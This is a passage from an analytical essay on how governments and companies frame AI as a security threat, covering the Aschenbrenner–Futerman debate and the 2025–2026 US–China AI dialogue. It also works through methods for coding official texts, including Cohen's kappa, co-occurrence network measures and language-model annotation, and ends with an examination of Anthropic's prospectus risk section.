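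Gideon Futerman, who works on existential risk, replied a few weeks later with an analysis based on Sears. By his count, the essay mentions national security 31 times and humanity six times. The word "existential" occurs seven times, but only one clearly refers to the risk that AI poses to the species, while three refer to an "existential race" with China. These counts are suggestive, though a writer can discuss human survival without using these words. Aschenbrenner says the scenario that most keeps him up at night is one in which China or another adversary steals an AI researcher's files just before progress takes off. This is better evidence, because the threat in the scenario is a foreign state and AI is the valuable thing it steals.

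Aschenbrenner mentions a duty "to the free world" and to all of humanity. Futerman notices that humanity comes second, but he allows that Aschenbrenner may sincerely believe an American victory would be good for everyone. That belief would make his argument a macrosecuritisation of the Cold War kind, with the free world as its referent object. Futerman thinks it would look just like national securitisation in practice.

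He mainly objects that the essay helps bring about the race it predicts. He expects that once a government believes its survival depends on superintelligence, it will race even if no serious competitor exists, and will rule out a pause or a joint international project. He points out that the Manhattan Project continued after the German bomb effort failed, and that American politicians in the Cold War worried about a "missile gap" that turned out to be imaginary.

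Aschenbrenner wants a lead of one or two years, rather than one or two months, so that the leader could spend perhaps six extra months making superintelligence safe. So he does care about the danger to humanity, and he proposes to deal with it through national victory. Futerman doubts that the leader would ever use the extra time for this. To build the lead, officials would first have to convince the country that every month counts, and then, at the moment of greatest tension, that it could spare six months.

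Secrecy could make this harder still. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) argues that researchers who use commercial models every day are harder to persuade with alarming claims because they can compare those claims with their own experience. Few people inside a classified programme have that experience, so claims about threats meet less resistance. The argument is theoretical, but the atomic bomb project offers some support for it. Several scientists there wanted international control, and officials with security clearances outmanoeuvred them.

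One of several objections from Futerman's readers was to his claim that national securitisation is "definitionally" dangerous to humanity. Sears's definition of macrosecuritisation failure already includes failure to deal with the threat, so saying that national securitisation leads to it assumes the bad outcome by definition, and a definition cannot establish what will happen. Futerman conceded that he had worded the point poorly and that the definition was slippery, and he could imagine a macrosecuritisation that failed while governments still acted effectively. The remaining claim is an empirical one about causes, which rests on Sears's cases and has their weaknesses.

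Another reader thought that cooperation might not be achievable. If governments will not agree to treat AI as a danger to humanity or to pause, the reader argued, people who fear AI may do better to approach national security officials, who at least take threats seriously. Futerman replied that other options exist, such as technical standards, testing of models and legal duties on companies. These do not require an emergency, and a race between nations would undermine them. He also observed that the Baruch Plan took only about a year to draw up and negotiate, so a shortage of time need not rule out an agreement. The negotiation failed, however, so the example is not very reassuring.

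Aschenbrenner may simply judge China to be the larger danger. He is optimistic that researchers with enough of a lead can learn to control superintelligence within months, so he has less reason to fear the machine than to fear who owns it. If so, he and Futerman disagree partly about how hard the technical problem is and how badly a Chinese government would use its power. An analyst can use securitisation theory to show which danger he puts first, but not whether he is wrong to do so.

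### When the two interests coincide

National security and the security of humanity can align, as the Biological Weapons Convention shows, though much of the debate treats them as competitors. The linkage between them is positive when a measure that protects the nation also protects humanity, and negative when protecting one endangers the other. A simple test is whether the government would be pleased or alarmed if its rival took the same measure.

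| Measure | What the country gains | If the rival does the same | Linkage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking orders for synthetic DNA | Terrorists find it harder to obtain a pathogen | Everyone is safer | Positive |
| Protecting a model's files from theft | Criminals and spies cannot copy it | Fewer dangerous copies exist | Mostly positive |
| Warning the other side about an AI agent that has escaped control | The rival is less likely to mistake an accident for an attack | The country gets warnings in return | Positive |
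| Racing to build superintelligence | A possible lead | The lead shrinks and both sides have less time for safety | Negative |
| Striking the rival's data centres | A possible delay to the rival's programme | War | Negative |

Protecting model files is only "mostly" positive because it also helps a country keep its lead. A government may value it for that reason and resent it when a rival does it well. Chip export controls raise a similar question, since their effect depends on whether they slow the race or provoke the other side to speed up.

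A national race may not even protect the nation. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which Futerman co-wrote, starts from Aschenbrenner's assumption that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. If so, the country that is behind has a reason to attack before its rival finishes, since it may see the completed system as a threat to its existence. The leader could not count on secrecy, because employees make mistakes, take bribes or change sides. A government that argues convincingly that superintelligence will be decisive therefore gives its rival more reason to strike. The argument holds only if the rival believes the advantage is real and close, and fears it more than retaliation by a nuclear power, which is a lot to assume. But anyone who accepts Aschenbrenner's premises about the technology should take it seriously.

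### China's own security talk

Most of these papers treat China as the rival and say little about how its leaders describe AI. Jinghan Zeng's *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China* (2021) examines the official discourse and argues that the central government presents AI as a security matter to mobilise local governments, companies, intellectuals and the public within China. Beijing seldom needs the permission to break rules that securitising actors are usually said to seek, but it does need provincial officials to spend money and firms to choose the right projects. It appeals to security to show them that the matter is serious.

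Zeng traces the appeal to an old anxiety about falling behind in technology and to the government's concern for regime security, meaning the survival of Communist Party rule. Tension with other great powers adds to both. He also thinks the strategy could backfire. It helps convince audiences at home but pushes policy towards an inward-looking technological nationalism that could damage the Chinese AI industry and the country's hopes of leading the field.

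Regime security complicates the choice between humanity and a nation, because a ruling party can be in danger when the country is not. In *ChatGPT as a security threat*, Zeng (2025) finds worries about both the country and the regime in Beijing's reaction to OpenAI's chatbot. ChatGPT's success made Chinese officials fear that they were losing the technological competition, and it raised the prospect of a chatbot giving millions of citizens unwelcome answers. The government introduced rules on generative AI to keep order at home while pushing Chinese developers to catch up.

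Then the success of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, alarmed the United States. Zeng describes this as a security dilemma, a situation in which each side's efforts to make itself safer look threatening to the other. An American who reads every Chinese statement on AI security as a plan to overtake the United States will miss the ones about censorship. The opposite mistake is to take Chinese references to the common good of mankind as proof that the government mainly wants to protect humanity. Comparing the vocabulary in a larger set of official texts would help to show how the emphasis varies.

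### The dialogue of 2026

In 2024 Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that humans must control any decision to fire nuclear weapons, but little cooperation on AI followed. In May 2026 Xi and Donald Trump agreed in Beijing to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said one purpose was "to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models", according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. This is a clear example of positive linkage, because both governments would like to keep such models from terrorists.

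At the White House in September, Trump and Xi went further and agreed to a dialogue on AI, which was to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The governments also agreed on a channel for alerting each other to AI incidents. The Americans call the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", and the White House claims that both leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (CBS News, 2026, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). But three days later a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called the talks the "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue" and said that the United Nations should have the central role in governing AI (Yeni Şafak, *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*).

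Trump and his officials use "superintelligence" for AI in general, not only for the kind of system that the people who signed the October 2025 statement wanted to prohibit. An analyst who counts every use of the word as a warning of extinction would badly misrepresent the administration.

Bessent's proposed agenda included autonomous agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to groups outside any government. These are dangers to people everywhere, but he used the risk-based grammar and did not present them as reasons to give up the competition. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November he said the talks should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and that the governments expected to exchange methods for testing models before release.

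Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that for the channel to work, each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on when an incident was serious enough to tell the other. Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, thought the modest results of the September summit might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow.

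Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. The next day Bessent announced that they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI [superintelligence] makes", as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). At least on Bessent's account, this extends the 2024 nuclear understanding to military decisions generally, though nobody announced a way to check compliance. Bessent also said the United States would keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China.

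On the day of the meeting, Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reported that the governments had yet to settle the details of the incident channel. Public accounts do not make clear whether the dialogue itself held a formal session in November. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen Trump also called AI "almost completely good" and said that his country opposed "any form of globalist regulation". He presented American leadership in AI as a source of prosperity as well as a matter of security.

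None of this amounts to a successful macrosecuritisation. Neither leader has told his public that AI threatens the survival of the species and that normal rules must give way. The closest precedent is probably the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. It reduced the risk of accidental war while both sides went on building missiles. If Sears's thesis is right, we should expect something similar here, with the two countries agreeing only to measures that neither change the balance of power nor slow either side down. We should expect the same if governments simply avoid agreements that require much sacrifice. Both explanations would be weakened if the two countries accepted a restraint that did require sacrifice, such as delaying their most capable models, while their leaders still talked about AI mainly as a contest between nations.

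## How to code and count a body of government texts

A close reading can show that an official once described AI as a contest with China. It cannot show whether officials usually describe it that way, or do so more often than they did three years ago. To answer questions about frequency, researchers collect many texts, sort passages into categories called codes, and count them. The work has seven steps:

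1. State the question.
2. Select the texts by a rule.
3. Write a codebook, which defines each category.
4. Code the passages.
5. Check whether a second coder gets the same results.
6. Count.
7. Go back to the passages behind the most important numbers and read them again.

The last step is the easiest to skip. A main finding in one of the two AI policy studies below seems to rest on a single occurrence of one word.

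### From a question to a codebook

Suppose an analyst wants to know whether White House texts about AI became more threat-based after Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. She needs documents of the same kind from before and after that date, because an executive order consists largely of instructions to agencies, whoever signs it. A usable rule would be to take every executive order and presidential memorandum since January 2021 that has "artificial intelligence" in its title. Anyone else who applied this rule would get the same list.

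The rule should not mention the thing she wants to measure. If she collects only documents that discuss AI and national security, nearly all of them will treat AI as a matter of national security, and she will learn nothing about how common this is. Keyword searches can also miss texts that use other words for the same subject. A search for only "artificial intelligence" could miss documents about "automated systems" or "superintelligence". Similarly, Shankaran, Lapesa and Wagner (2026), who reviewed collections of texts that could help researchers study attempts to make people afraid, say in *From Emotion to Expression* that they came across the concept of securitisation late, after consulting a political scientist.

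A codebook tells the coder when to apply each code and when not to. An entry for a code called "foreign adversary" might look like this:

- Definition: the passage presents a foreign state, or people working for it, as a source of danger connected with AI.
- Include: "Beijing could use stolen models to attack our power grid."
- Exclude: China as a market or research partner, and "adversarial attacks" in the technical sense of inputs that fool a model.
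- Doubtful cases: apply the code to "strategic competitor" only if the same passage mentions a harm.

Having a computer count the word "adversary" would be quicker, but Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) point out in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* that such a rule, though easy to repeat, usually fails to measure the concept the researcher has in mind. In AI policy, for example, "control" can refer to export controls, arms control or a person's ability to switch off a machine, which belong to different arguments.

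Even a well-chosen word can need different codes in different contexts. *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) uses a scheme for coding news reports about political conflict. Under its rules, announcing a hunger strike counts as threatening, carrying it out as protesting, and ending it as yielding.

The codebook must also define the unit of text to be coded, which may be a sentence, a paragraph or a whole document. If a paragraph mentions China in its first sentence and biological weapons in its last, the two codes occur together if the unit is a paragraph but not if it is a sentence. Before coding all the texts, it is sensible to test the codebook on a small random sample and rewrite any entries that are hard to apply.

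### Whether two coders agree

If two people read the same passages and assign different codes, the counts depend on who did the reading. The simplest check is the percentage of passages they code the same way, but this can be high by chance. When only one passage in twenty mentions an adversary, a coder who never applies that code will still agree with a careful colleague 95 per cent of the time.

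A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

It equals 1 when the coders always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance. In the following invented example, Ana and Ben each code two sets of 100 passages, deciding whether each passage is threat-based. Such passages are fairly common in one set and rare in the other.

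| Invented data | Common | Rare |
|---|---|---|
| Both say yes | 14 | 4 |
| Only Ana says yes | 6 | 6 |
| Only Ben says yes | 6 | 6 |
| Both say no | 74 | 84 |
| Observed agreement | 88% | 88% |
| Chance agreement | 68% | 82% |
| Kappa | 0.63 | 0.33 |

In the common set, each coder said yes to 20 passages. If they had answered at random at that rate, they would have agreed on about 68 passages, with both saying yes to about 4 (0.2 × 0.2) and no to about 64 (0.8 × 0.8). They actually agreed on 88, which is 20 more than chance out of a possible 32. In the rare set, they agreed on only 6 more than chance out of a possible 18. Their raw agreement is the same in both sets, but in the rare set at least one coder said yes to 16 passages, and both said yes to only 4 of them.

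Methodologists often ask for a value of 0.8 and accept about 0.67 for tentative conclusions. These thresholds are conventions, and the same value is harder to reach when one category dominates, as *Me and My Bot* (2026), a study of online discussions about AI companions, found with its own codes. Coders are also much less likely to agree by chance when they have many categories to choose from. *Are We Just Applying LLMs?* (2026) reports that two coders of research papers agreed 65.9 per cent of the time when they chose among 22 topics and 86.4 per cent when they chose among three options. The kappas, which correct for chance agreement, were much closer, at 0.624 and 0.680.

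Researchers with more than two coders often use Krippendorff's alpha, which has the same logic and nearly the same scale. Nakamura and colleagues used it to measure their own agreement on texts from 14 published political science studies. The three authors, all doctoral students, each coded 100 texts per study without discussing them. The study closest to AI concerns who securitises climate change at the United Nations. On that task they agreed 87 per cent of the time, but alpha was only 0.431, partly because few of the texts belonged in the category. A trained team would probably do better, since these coders had no practice round, but security talk still seems hard to code.

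A better codebook improves agreement a lot. For another task, about an adversary's domestic politics, Nakamura and colleagues wrote clearer definitions and added rules for mixed cases. Agreement among the three rose from about 0.27 to 0.64.

Many researchers don't report how often their coders agreed. In the review by Shankaran and colleagues, only 22 of the 33 hand-coded collections came with a measure of agreement. But high agreement does not prove that the codes are right. Two coders who tick "threat" whenever the word appears will agree perfectly, and both will wrongly count "this poses no threat" as a threat.

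### Twenty-five American texts

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells applied critical discourse analysis, the close study of how wording distributes authority and power, to their 25 American texts, which they call speech acts. The texts come from government, technical and scientific organisations, and the press. Each had to be an official document or public statement from a speaker with power or recognised expertise. For government texts, they searched the websites of executive departments for documents that explicitly connect AI with national security, technological risks or emerging threats. They also deliberately included texts with nuanced or contradictory views, and two of the 25 turned out to be ordinary politics.

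The search selected only texts connected with security or risk, so the corpus is suited to comparing kinds of security talk but not to estimating how common such talk is.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells coded the texts in Atlas.ti, a program for attaching labels to passages. They took their first codes from securitisation theory and added others after a first round of analysis, for a total of thirty. The most frequent were "security" (1,367 codings), "risk" (1,135), "control" (659) and "militarization" (575). The article gives totals for only nine of the thirty codes and omits the codebook's definitions and any measure of agreement between coders. It sometimes calls the codes "terms", so it is unclear whether a coding records a judgement about a passage or merely the presence of a word. If it records a word, the count for "security" includes every mention of the Department of Homeland Security.

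Long documents also dominate the totals. The corpus includes the 22-word extinction statement of 2023 and Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness", which is about 165 pages long, and each counts as one speech act. The nine published totals add up to 5,512 codings, and the extinction statement can have contributed only a handful of them.

For comparisons between documents, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells sensibly use density instead, meaning each code's share of all the codings in one document. They compare President Biden's executive order of 2023 with a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a body set up to advise Congress and the president:

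| Code | Commission report, 2019 | Executive order, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| "Militarization" | 10.67% | 1.60% |
| "Regulation" | 3.34% | 20.32% |

The commission also refers to China 696 times, and "adversary" makes up 5.5 per cent of its codings. In the executive order, "risk" alone accounts for 42.24 per cent of codings. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells conclude that the commission wrote mainly in the threat-based grammar and the White House in the risk-based one.

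Density has its own weaknesses. The shares in a document must add up to 100 per cent, so writing more about the armed forces lowers the score for regulation, even if the amount written about regulation stays the same. Counting codings per thousand words would avoid this. Precise percentages can also be based on very few codings. The figures for the executive order fit a total of 187 codings almost exactly, which would mean that "militarization" occurs three times. This total is inferred from the percentages, and larger totals are possible.

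#### Institution or party?

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells attribute the difference mainly to the type of institution. Defence and security bodies have a mandate to look for enemies, while departments with general duties tend to fit a new problem into the rules they already have. As further evidence, they cite a 2020 report by the Congressional Research Service, which prepares briefings for lawmakers, where "militarization" makes up 43.7 per cent of all codings. But that report is about AI and national security, and a neutral description of what armies do with AI would presumably score as highly as an alarmed one. The code may therefore measure a document's topic as much as its grammar.

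Their second explanation is partisanship. Most of the threat-based documents date from Trump's first term and most of the risk-based ones from Biden's. They call this inconclusive because the documents contain too few relevant references to compare densities. Trump's 2019 executive order has a section on protecting the American advantage in AI, but his 2020 order treats defence more in terms of indirect consequences, much as Biden's does.

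These texts also make the two explanations hard to separate. The commission and the Congressional Research Service both wrote during Trump's first term, and both were outside the White House, so either fact could explain their tone. Comparing Trump's executive orders with Biden's would better test the partisan explanation, because the institution and the type of document would stay the same. Trump's 2020 order suggests the difference might be small.

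### How closely two codes are connected

Analysts often want to know which codes occur together, because this shows what speakers associate with what. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells report that "security" occurs with "risk" 145 times and with "threat" 90 times. This seems to show that American speakers connect security more closely with risk, but "risk" is also three times as common. The last two columns of this table are arithmetic from their published counts:

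| Code | Total | With "security" | Share of the code's own uses | Overlap divided by union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Risk" | 1,135 | 145 | 12.8% | 0.062 |
| "Threat" | 383 | 90 | 23.5% | 0.054 |

A much larger share of the uses of "threat" than of "risk" occur with "security". "Risk" scores slightly higher in the last column, which divides the number of times both codes occur together by the number of times at least one occurs. This measure favours pairs of codes that are used about equally often. Even if every use of "threat" had occurred with "security", its score would have been only 0.28, whereas "risk" could have reached 0.83.

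Both measures are valid. The share measures how often speakers who mention a threat also mention security, and the overlap measures how far the two codes apply to the same passages. An analyst should choose between them before looking at the numbers, to avoid the temptation to pick the one that gives the preferred answer.

Some connections hold whichever measure is used. "Regulation" occurs with "risk" 66 times and with "threat" 7 times, and is closer to "risk" by all three measures. That supports the claim that speakers who talk about risk think in terms of rules. "Catastrophic" occurs with "control" 41 times and never with "militarization", which suggests that the people who warned of catastrophe and the people who wrote about armies were taking part in separate discussions.

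### Three governments and the word "safety"

In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Guo and Zhang (2026) ask whether the European Union, the United States and China mean the same thing by AI safety. They argue that once officials accept AI as a security problem, they deal with it through existing institutions. On this view, European officials will see AI as a product to certify, American officials as a system to optimise, and Chinese officials as social infrastructure to keep stable.

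To test this, they collected official texts from 2023 to 2025, including the EU's AI Act, Biden's executive order and China's Global AI Governance Initiative. A program joined fixed phrases such as "conformity assessment" into single units, called tokens. It then moved a window of 15 tokens through each corpus and recorded which terms appeared together. Terms that did so more often than chance would predict received a link, which produced a network for each government. Guo and Zhang calculate three kinds of centrality:

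- Degree centrality is the share of the other terms to which a term has a link.
- Eigenvector centrality is high when a term has links to terms that are themselves well connected.
- Betweenness centrality is high when the shortest route between other terms often runs through this one.

The terms with the highest degree centrality are "high risk" in the EU (0.367), "risk" in the United States (0.388) and *anquan*, which means both safety and security, in China (0.286). The terms with the highest eigenvector centrality are conformity assessment in the EU, education and employment in the United States, and generated content in China. Guo and Zhang take this second list as a sign of where each government exercises its power.

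#### The nearest neighbours of "safety"

They use normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI) to find the words most specifically associated with safety. P(x) is the share of windows that contain the term x, and P(x, y) is the share that contain both x and y.

PMI(x, y) = log₂ [ P(x, y) / (P(x) × P(y)) ]

NPMI(x, y) = PMI(x, y) / −log₂ P(x, y)

The first line compares how often two terms appear together with how often they would do so by chance. The second puts the result on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means they appear together as often as expected by chance.

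In the American corpus, "safety" appears in 280 windows, "robustness" in 15, and both together in 14. Guo and Zhang do not give the total number of windows, but working back from their scores gives about 2,012. By chance, the two words would appear together in about 2.1 windows (280 × 15 / 2,012). The actual count of 14 is 6.7 times as many, and the base-2 logarithm of 6.7 is 2.75. Both words appear in 0.7 per cent of windows (14 / 2,012), and the negative base-2 logarithm of that share is 7.17. Dividing 2.75 by 7.17 gives 0.383, the published score.

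The nearest neighbours of "safety" are different in each corpus:

| Corpus | Nearest neighbour | NPMI | Neighbour's windows that also contain "safety" |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Health | 0.517 | 715 of 975 |
| United States | Robustness | 0.383 | 14 of 15 |
| China | Stability (*wending*) | 0.242 | 128 of 135 |

The American result is much too weak to support Guo and Zhang's view that these results confirm all three predictions. It probably depends on one passage, which is not enough for a claim about how the American government understands safety. The window moves one token at a time, so a word that occurs once usually appears in 15 windows. "Employment", for example, occurs 16 times and appears in exactly 240 windows. "Robustness" appears in 15, so it apparently occurs once in the whole American corpus. "Reliability", the second-nearest neighbour, also appears in 15 windows and shares 12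 of them with "safety", so it probably comes from the same passage.

The American corpus also seems oddly small. It has about 2,012 windows, and so about as many tokens, but Biden's order alone has many thousands of words. The terms in the appendix account for more than 1,900 of the corpus's tokens, so Guo and Zhang must have removed nearly all the other words before they ran the window. Fifteen tokens could then cover a paragraph or more of the original text, rather than the single clause they intended.

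Scores from different corpora are not comparable either. *Anquan* appears in more than a third of all Chinese windows, which makes it hard for any neighbouring word to score highly. The word for rights and interests scores only 0.225, even though *anquan* appears in all 75 of its windows. China's 0.242 therefore does not indicate a weaker connection than America's 0.383.

Guo and Zhang also describe *anquan* as a "super-node" that bridges technical and political terms. But "safety" has the same degree centrality, 0.286, in all three networks. *Anquan* scores 0.051 on betweenness, the usual measure of bridging, while the Chinese term for research and development scores 0.298.

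#### Do the three govern different things?

Guo and Zhang argue from these networks that the three governments use the same words for fundamentally different objects, so technical adjustments alone cannot align their rules. They call this structural incommensurability.

Part of the difference probably comes from the choice of texts. The AI Act is a binding law in the tradition of European product regulation, and it repeats "health, safety and fundamental rights" many times. "Health" and "safety" would therefore appear together whatever European officials thought about AI. The United States has no comparable federal law. The most frequent term in its corpus is "automated system", with 209 uses against 151 for "AI" on its own. The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a non-binding White House paper of 2022, uses that term, which suggests that the corpus draws heavily on documents of that kind.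 A fairer comparison would use texts of the same type, such as rules for medical devices in all three places.

Translation also creates a difference, because Chinese uses *anquan* for both "safety" and "security". A study that looks for the words closest to "safety" in English texts and to *anquan* in Chinese texts will almost automatically find more about national security in the Chinese ones. Researchers could merge "safety" and "security" in the English texts and rerun the analysis, or have Chinese readers decide which sense each passage uses.

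The American texts also include Biden's order, which has since been revoked, so the network partly describes a policy that no longer exists. If a change of president can alter the network so much, the pattern may reflect one administration rather than a lasting American way of governing.

Governments can have different concerns and still regulate the same thing, so even perfect data on their concerns would not show that they regulate different things. One country may regulate cars mainly because of crashes and another mainly because of exhaust fumes, but they can still agree on a standard for brakes. A single chatbot can likewise fall under European rules about rights and Chinese rules about content. The incident channel that the United States and China agreed on in 2026 suggests that they have at least one object of regulation in common, although the channel's details remain open.

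The more modest claim that officials in Brussels and Beijing associate safety with different goals is plausible and better supported. The EU corpus contains "health" 83 times, and "stability" appears in nearly all the windows of text around *anquan*, although it seems to occur only nine times.

### Coding with language models

Reading hundreds of documents takes months, so many researchers now have language models apply the codebook. In the study by Nakamura and colleagues, 13 models coded the same texts under the same instructions as three doctoral students. On the seven tasks where the students agreed best, their average agreement (alpha) was 0.61, and every model except the oldest agreed with them at between 0.47 and 0.64. On the other seven, the students' average was 0.28, and the same models agreed with them at between 0.29 and 0.44. A recent model was about as good as another student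 without training. On the harder tasks that isn't good enough, because codes that people assign with an agreement of 0.28 are too unreliable to base a study on.

The models also matched people less often on texts that people coded differently from one another. On the easier tasks, a model matched the third student about 89 per cent of the time when the other two agreed, and about 66 per cent when they disagreed. Nakamura and colleagues infer that many disagreements come from ambiguous texts or rules, so a researcher should not assume that the model is wrong whenever it differs from a person. This seems right, but people and models can also make the same mistake. A language model helped to draft the codebooks, which might have made them better suited to the models.

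In a study by He and colleagues, four small open models classified political events. Their scores ran from 0 to 1 and gave rare categories as much weight as common ones. A detailed codebook with examples raised the average score from 0.457 to 0.633. But listing the same codebook entries in reverse order changed 21.2 per cent of the labels. Accuracy stayed almost the same, so a researcher who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

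He and colleagues also swapped the category names, so that the definition of a protest, for example, appeared under the name "mobilize". Scores fell below 0.2. The test was slightly flawed because some of the old names remained in the instructions, but it suggests that models may follow the familiar meaning of a label instead of its definition. This could matter for securitisation, where "threat" has a narrower meaning than in everyday English. Larger models may do better, but He and colleagues did not test any.

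Models need good codebooks as much as people do. *Conduct Under Pressure* (2026), a study of chatbot conversations rather than politics, found that six model coders matched the author's labels with kappas of 0.84 to 0.91 when they had a full codebook, and 0.68 to 0.81 when they had a simpler set of rules. A model can also propose a codebook. One in the same study proposed 34 categories, but several later failed the reliability check, and identifying those required human labels.

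An analyst can have several models code the corpus and then read the texts on which they disagree. She should also run the codebook in more than one order, and publish it with the names and versions of the models. For texts that remain ambiguous, Nakamura and colleagues recommend reporting a range. Suppose she has 100 White House texts from the current administration (the numbers are invented). If 30 are clearly threat-based, 50 clearly are not and 20 could go either way, the share of threat-based texts lies between 30 and 50 per cent. If the range for the previous administration was 25 to 35 per cent, the two ranges overlap, and she cannot yet say that the share has changed.

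## How to analyse statements that treat AI and its dangers as economic value

Companies that warn about AI usually have a product to sell, and governments that warn about losing an AI race usually have an industry to promote. Economic-asset framing presents AI, its power or even its danger as a source of revenue, company value or national advantage. It can occur in the same sentence as a securitising move, so a coder who looks only for the three grammars will miss it.

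People tend to confuse four kinds of statement about danger and money. Imagine a man selling a guard dog:

- "He could take a burglar's arm off." The danger proves that the dog works.
- "Other kennels sell dogs that bite children. We train ours." The danger is a reason to buy from this kennel.
- "If you don't buy him, your neighbour will." The danger is that somebody else gets the dog.
- "He has bitten two postmen, and your insurance may not cover a third." The danger is a cost, and the seller mentions it so that the buyer cannot sue him later.

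Only the remark about the postmen gives the buyer a reason to pay less.

### The four kinds in AI

OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 is a well-known example of danger being taken as proof of a product's power. OpenAI described the new language model but withheld the full version "due to our concerns about malicious applications of the technology". Readers could easily conclude that a model too dangerous to publish must be very good. OpenAI did not say so in that sentence, so an analyst should record whether the speaker makes the link or leaves it to the audience. OpenAI released the full model that November, having seen no strong evidence of misuse.

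A firm that makes safety its brand attributes the danger to the whole technology and presents itself as the safe supplier. Carmakers, for example, can advertise safety only because everybody knows that cars crash. In a letter to investors in Anthropic's share prospectus of 26 October 2026, the founders call the company "a deeply values-driven organization" and say they set it up largely to help the world gain AI's benefits and avoid its dangers. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that the company also courts business customers by emphasising how seriously it takes safety.

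What those customers are paying for depends on what "safe" means. A bank may want a chatbot that never insults people or reveals their account details, which has little to do with whether a future system will obey its makers. De, Lima and Zou (2026) study how generative AI firms define the word. An analyst should establish how each text uses "safe" before treating the text as a warning about catastrophe, and should also check who wrote it. Nieborg, Karppi and boyd work with 44 texts by and about OpenAI. In such a collection, a sentence that calls the technology dangerous is a company's claim about its own product if OpenAI wrote it, and an outsider's judgement if a journalist did.

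Some statements treat AI as a national economic prize and the danger as a rival winning it. The international summit on AI was called the AI Safety Summit when Britain hosted it in 2023 and the AI Action Summit when it met in Paris in February 2025. J. D. Vance, the American vice-president, told the Paris meeting on 11 February that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". President Macron used the summit to announce €109 billion of investment in AI in France. In America's AI Action Plan, published on 23 July, the White House predicted that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will "reap broad economic and military benefits".

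An analyst can distinguish a national prize from an ordinary economic promise by asking whether the promise would make sense without a rival. A promise that AI will cure diseases would be just as attractive, but a promise to win the race would make no sense. Most of the Action Plan is still ordinary politics, such as faster permits for data centres and help for exporters, though it also recommends testing advanced models for national security risks. A speaker who says that losing the race would threaten the nation's survival, and that normal rules must therefore be set aside, has moved on to national securitisation.

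A company can also disclose danger to investors as a liability. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" could cover the harm from an AI catastrophe, as quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

| Kind of statement | What a real danger does to value | If the danger proved imaginary |
|---|---|---|
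| Danger as proof of power | Makes the product look more capable | The product would seem weaker |
| Safety as a brand | Gives customers a reason to prefer the careful firm | The firm would lose a selling point |
| AI as a national prize | Makes it urgent to beat the rival | There would be less reason to hurry |
| Danger as a liability | Makes the shares worth less | Shareholders would be relieved |

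The last column is useful for doubtful passages. If the speaker would be better off without the danger, the statement is probably a disclosure.

### Anthropic's prospectus

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public for the first time has to file a registration statement called an S-1. Anthropic's has 335 pages, and 93 of them (27.8 per cent) cover risk factors, the things that could cost shareholders money. SpaceX, which went public in June 2026, used 38 of more than 250 pages for risk factors, or about 15 per cent at most. Anthropic's risk section is 69,800 words long, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026).

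The length of a risk section is a poor measure of how dangerous a company's technology is. The next longest in Mills's comparison, at 50,400 words, belongs to Quantinuum, whose quantum computers are not generally considered an extinction risk. Meta's has 15,600 words. Anthropic's 93 pages also cover staff retention, local opposition to data centres, dependence on a few large customers and its dispute with the Pentagon. To measure how much of the section concerns catastrophe, an analyst has to code its passages by topic.

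#### The sentence about humanity

Most headlines quoted the phrase "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The full sentence, which appears in ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026), has 61 words, less than a thousandth of the risk section. It begins "Concerns have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers", and also mentions regulators, policymakers and people in the industry. They worry that "sufficiently advanced AI systems" could pose such risks if developers do not take appropriate precautions, particularly if people misuse the systems, turn them into weapons or let them act with great autonomy.

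The referent object is humanity, as in the extinction statement of 2023. But Anthropic is reporting a worry that some of its staff share, not giving the company's opinion. The sentence contains no deadline, demand or probability. Elsewhere, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 per cent, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026).

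Journalists made the sentence stronger. Under its headline, ABC News writes that Anthropic says "its products" could pose an existential risk, and CBS News likewise attributes the danger to Anthropic's technology. The original sentence is about advanced AI in general, including systems that competitors might build, and both summaries leave out its condition about precautions.

Zvi Mowshowitz read the filing closely and came to nearly the opposite conclusion from the headline writers. In his AI newsletter, thezvi, he complains that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and that Anthropic plays the danger down "quite a lot". He thinks the company wants to claim a great mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal business.

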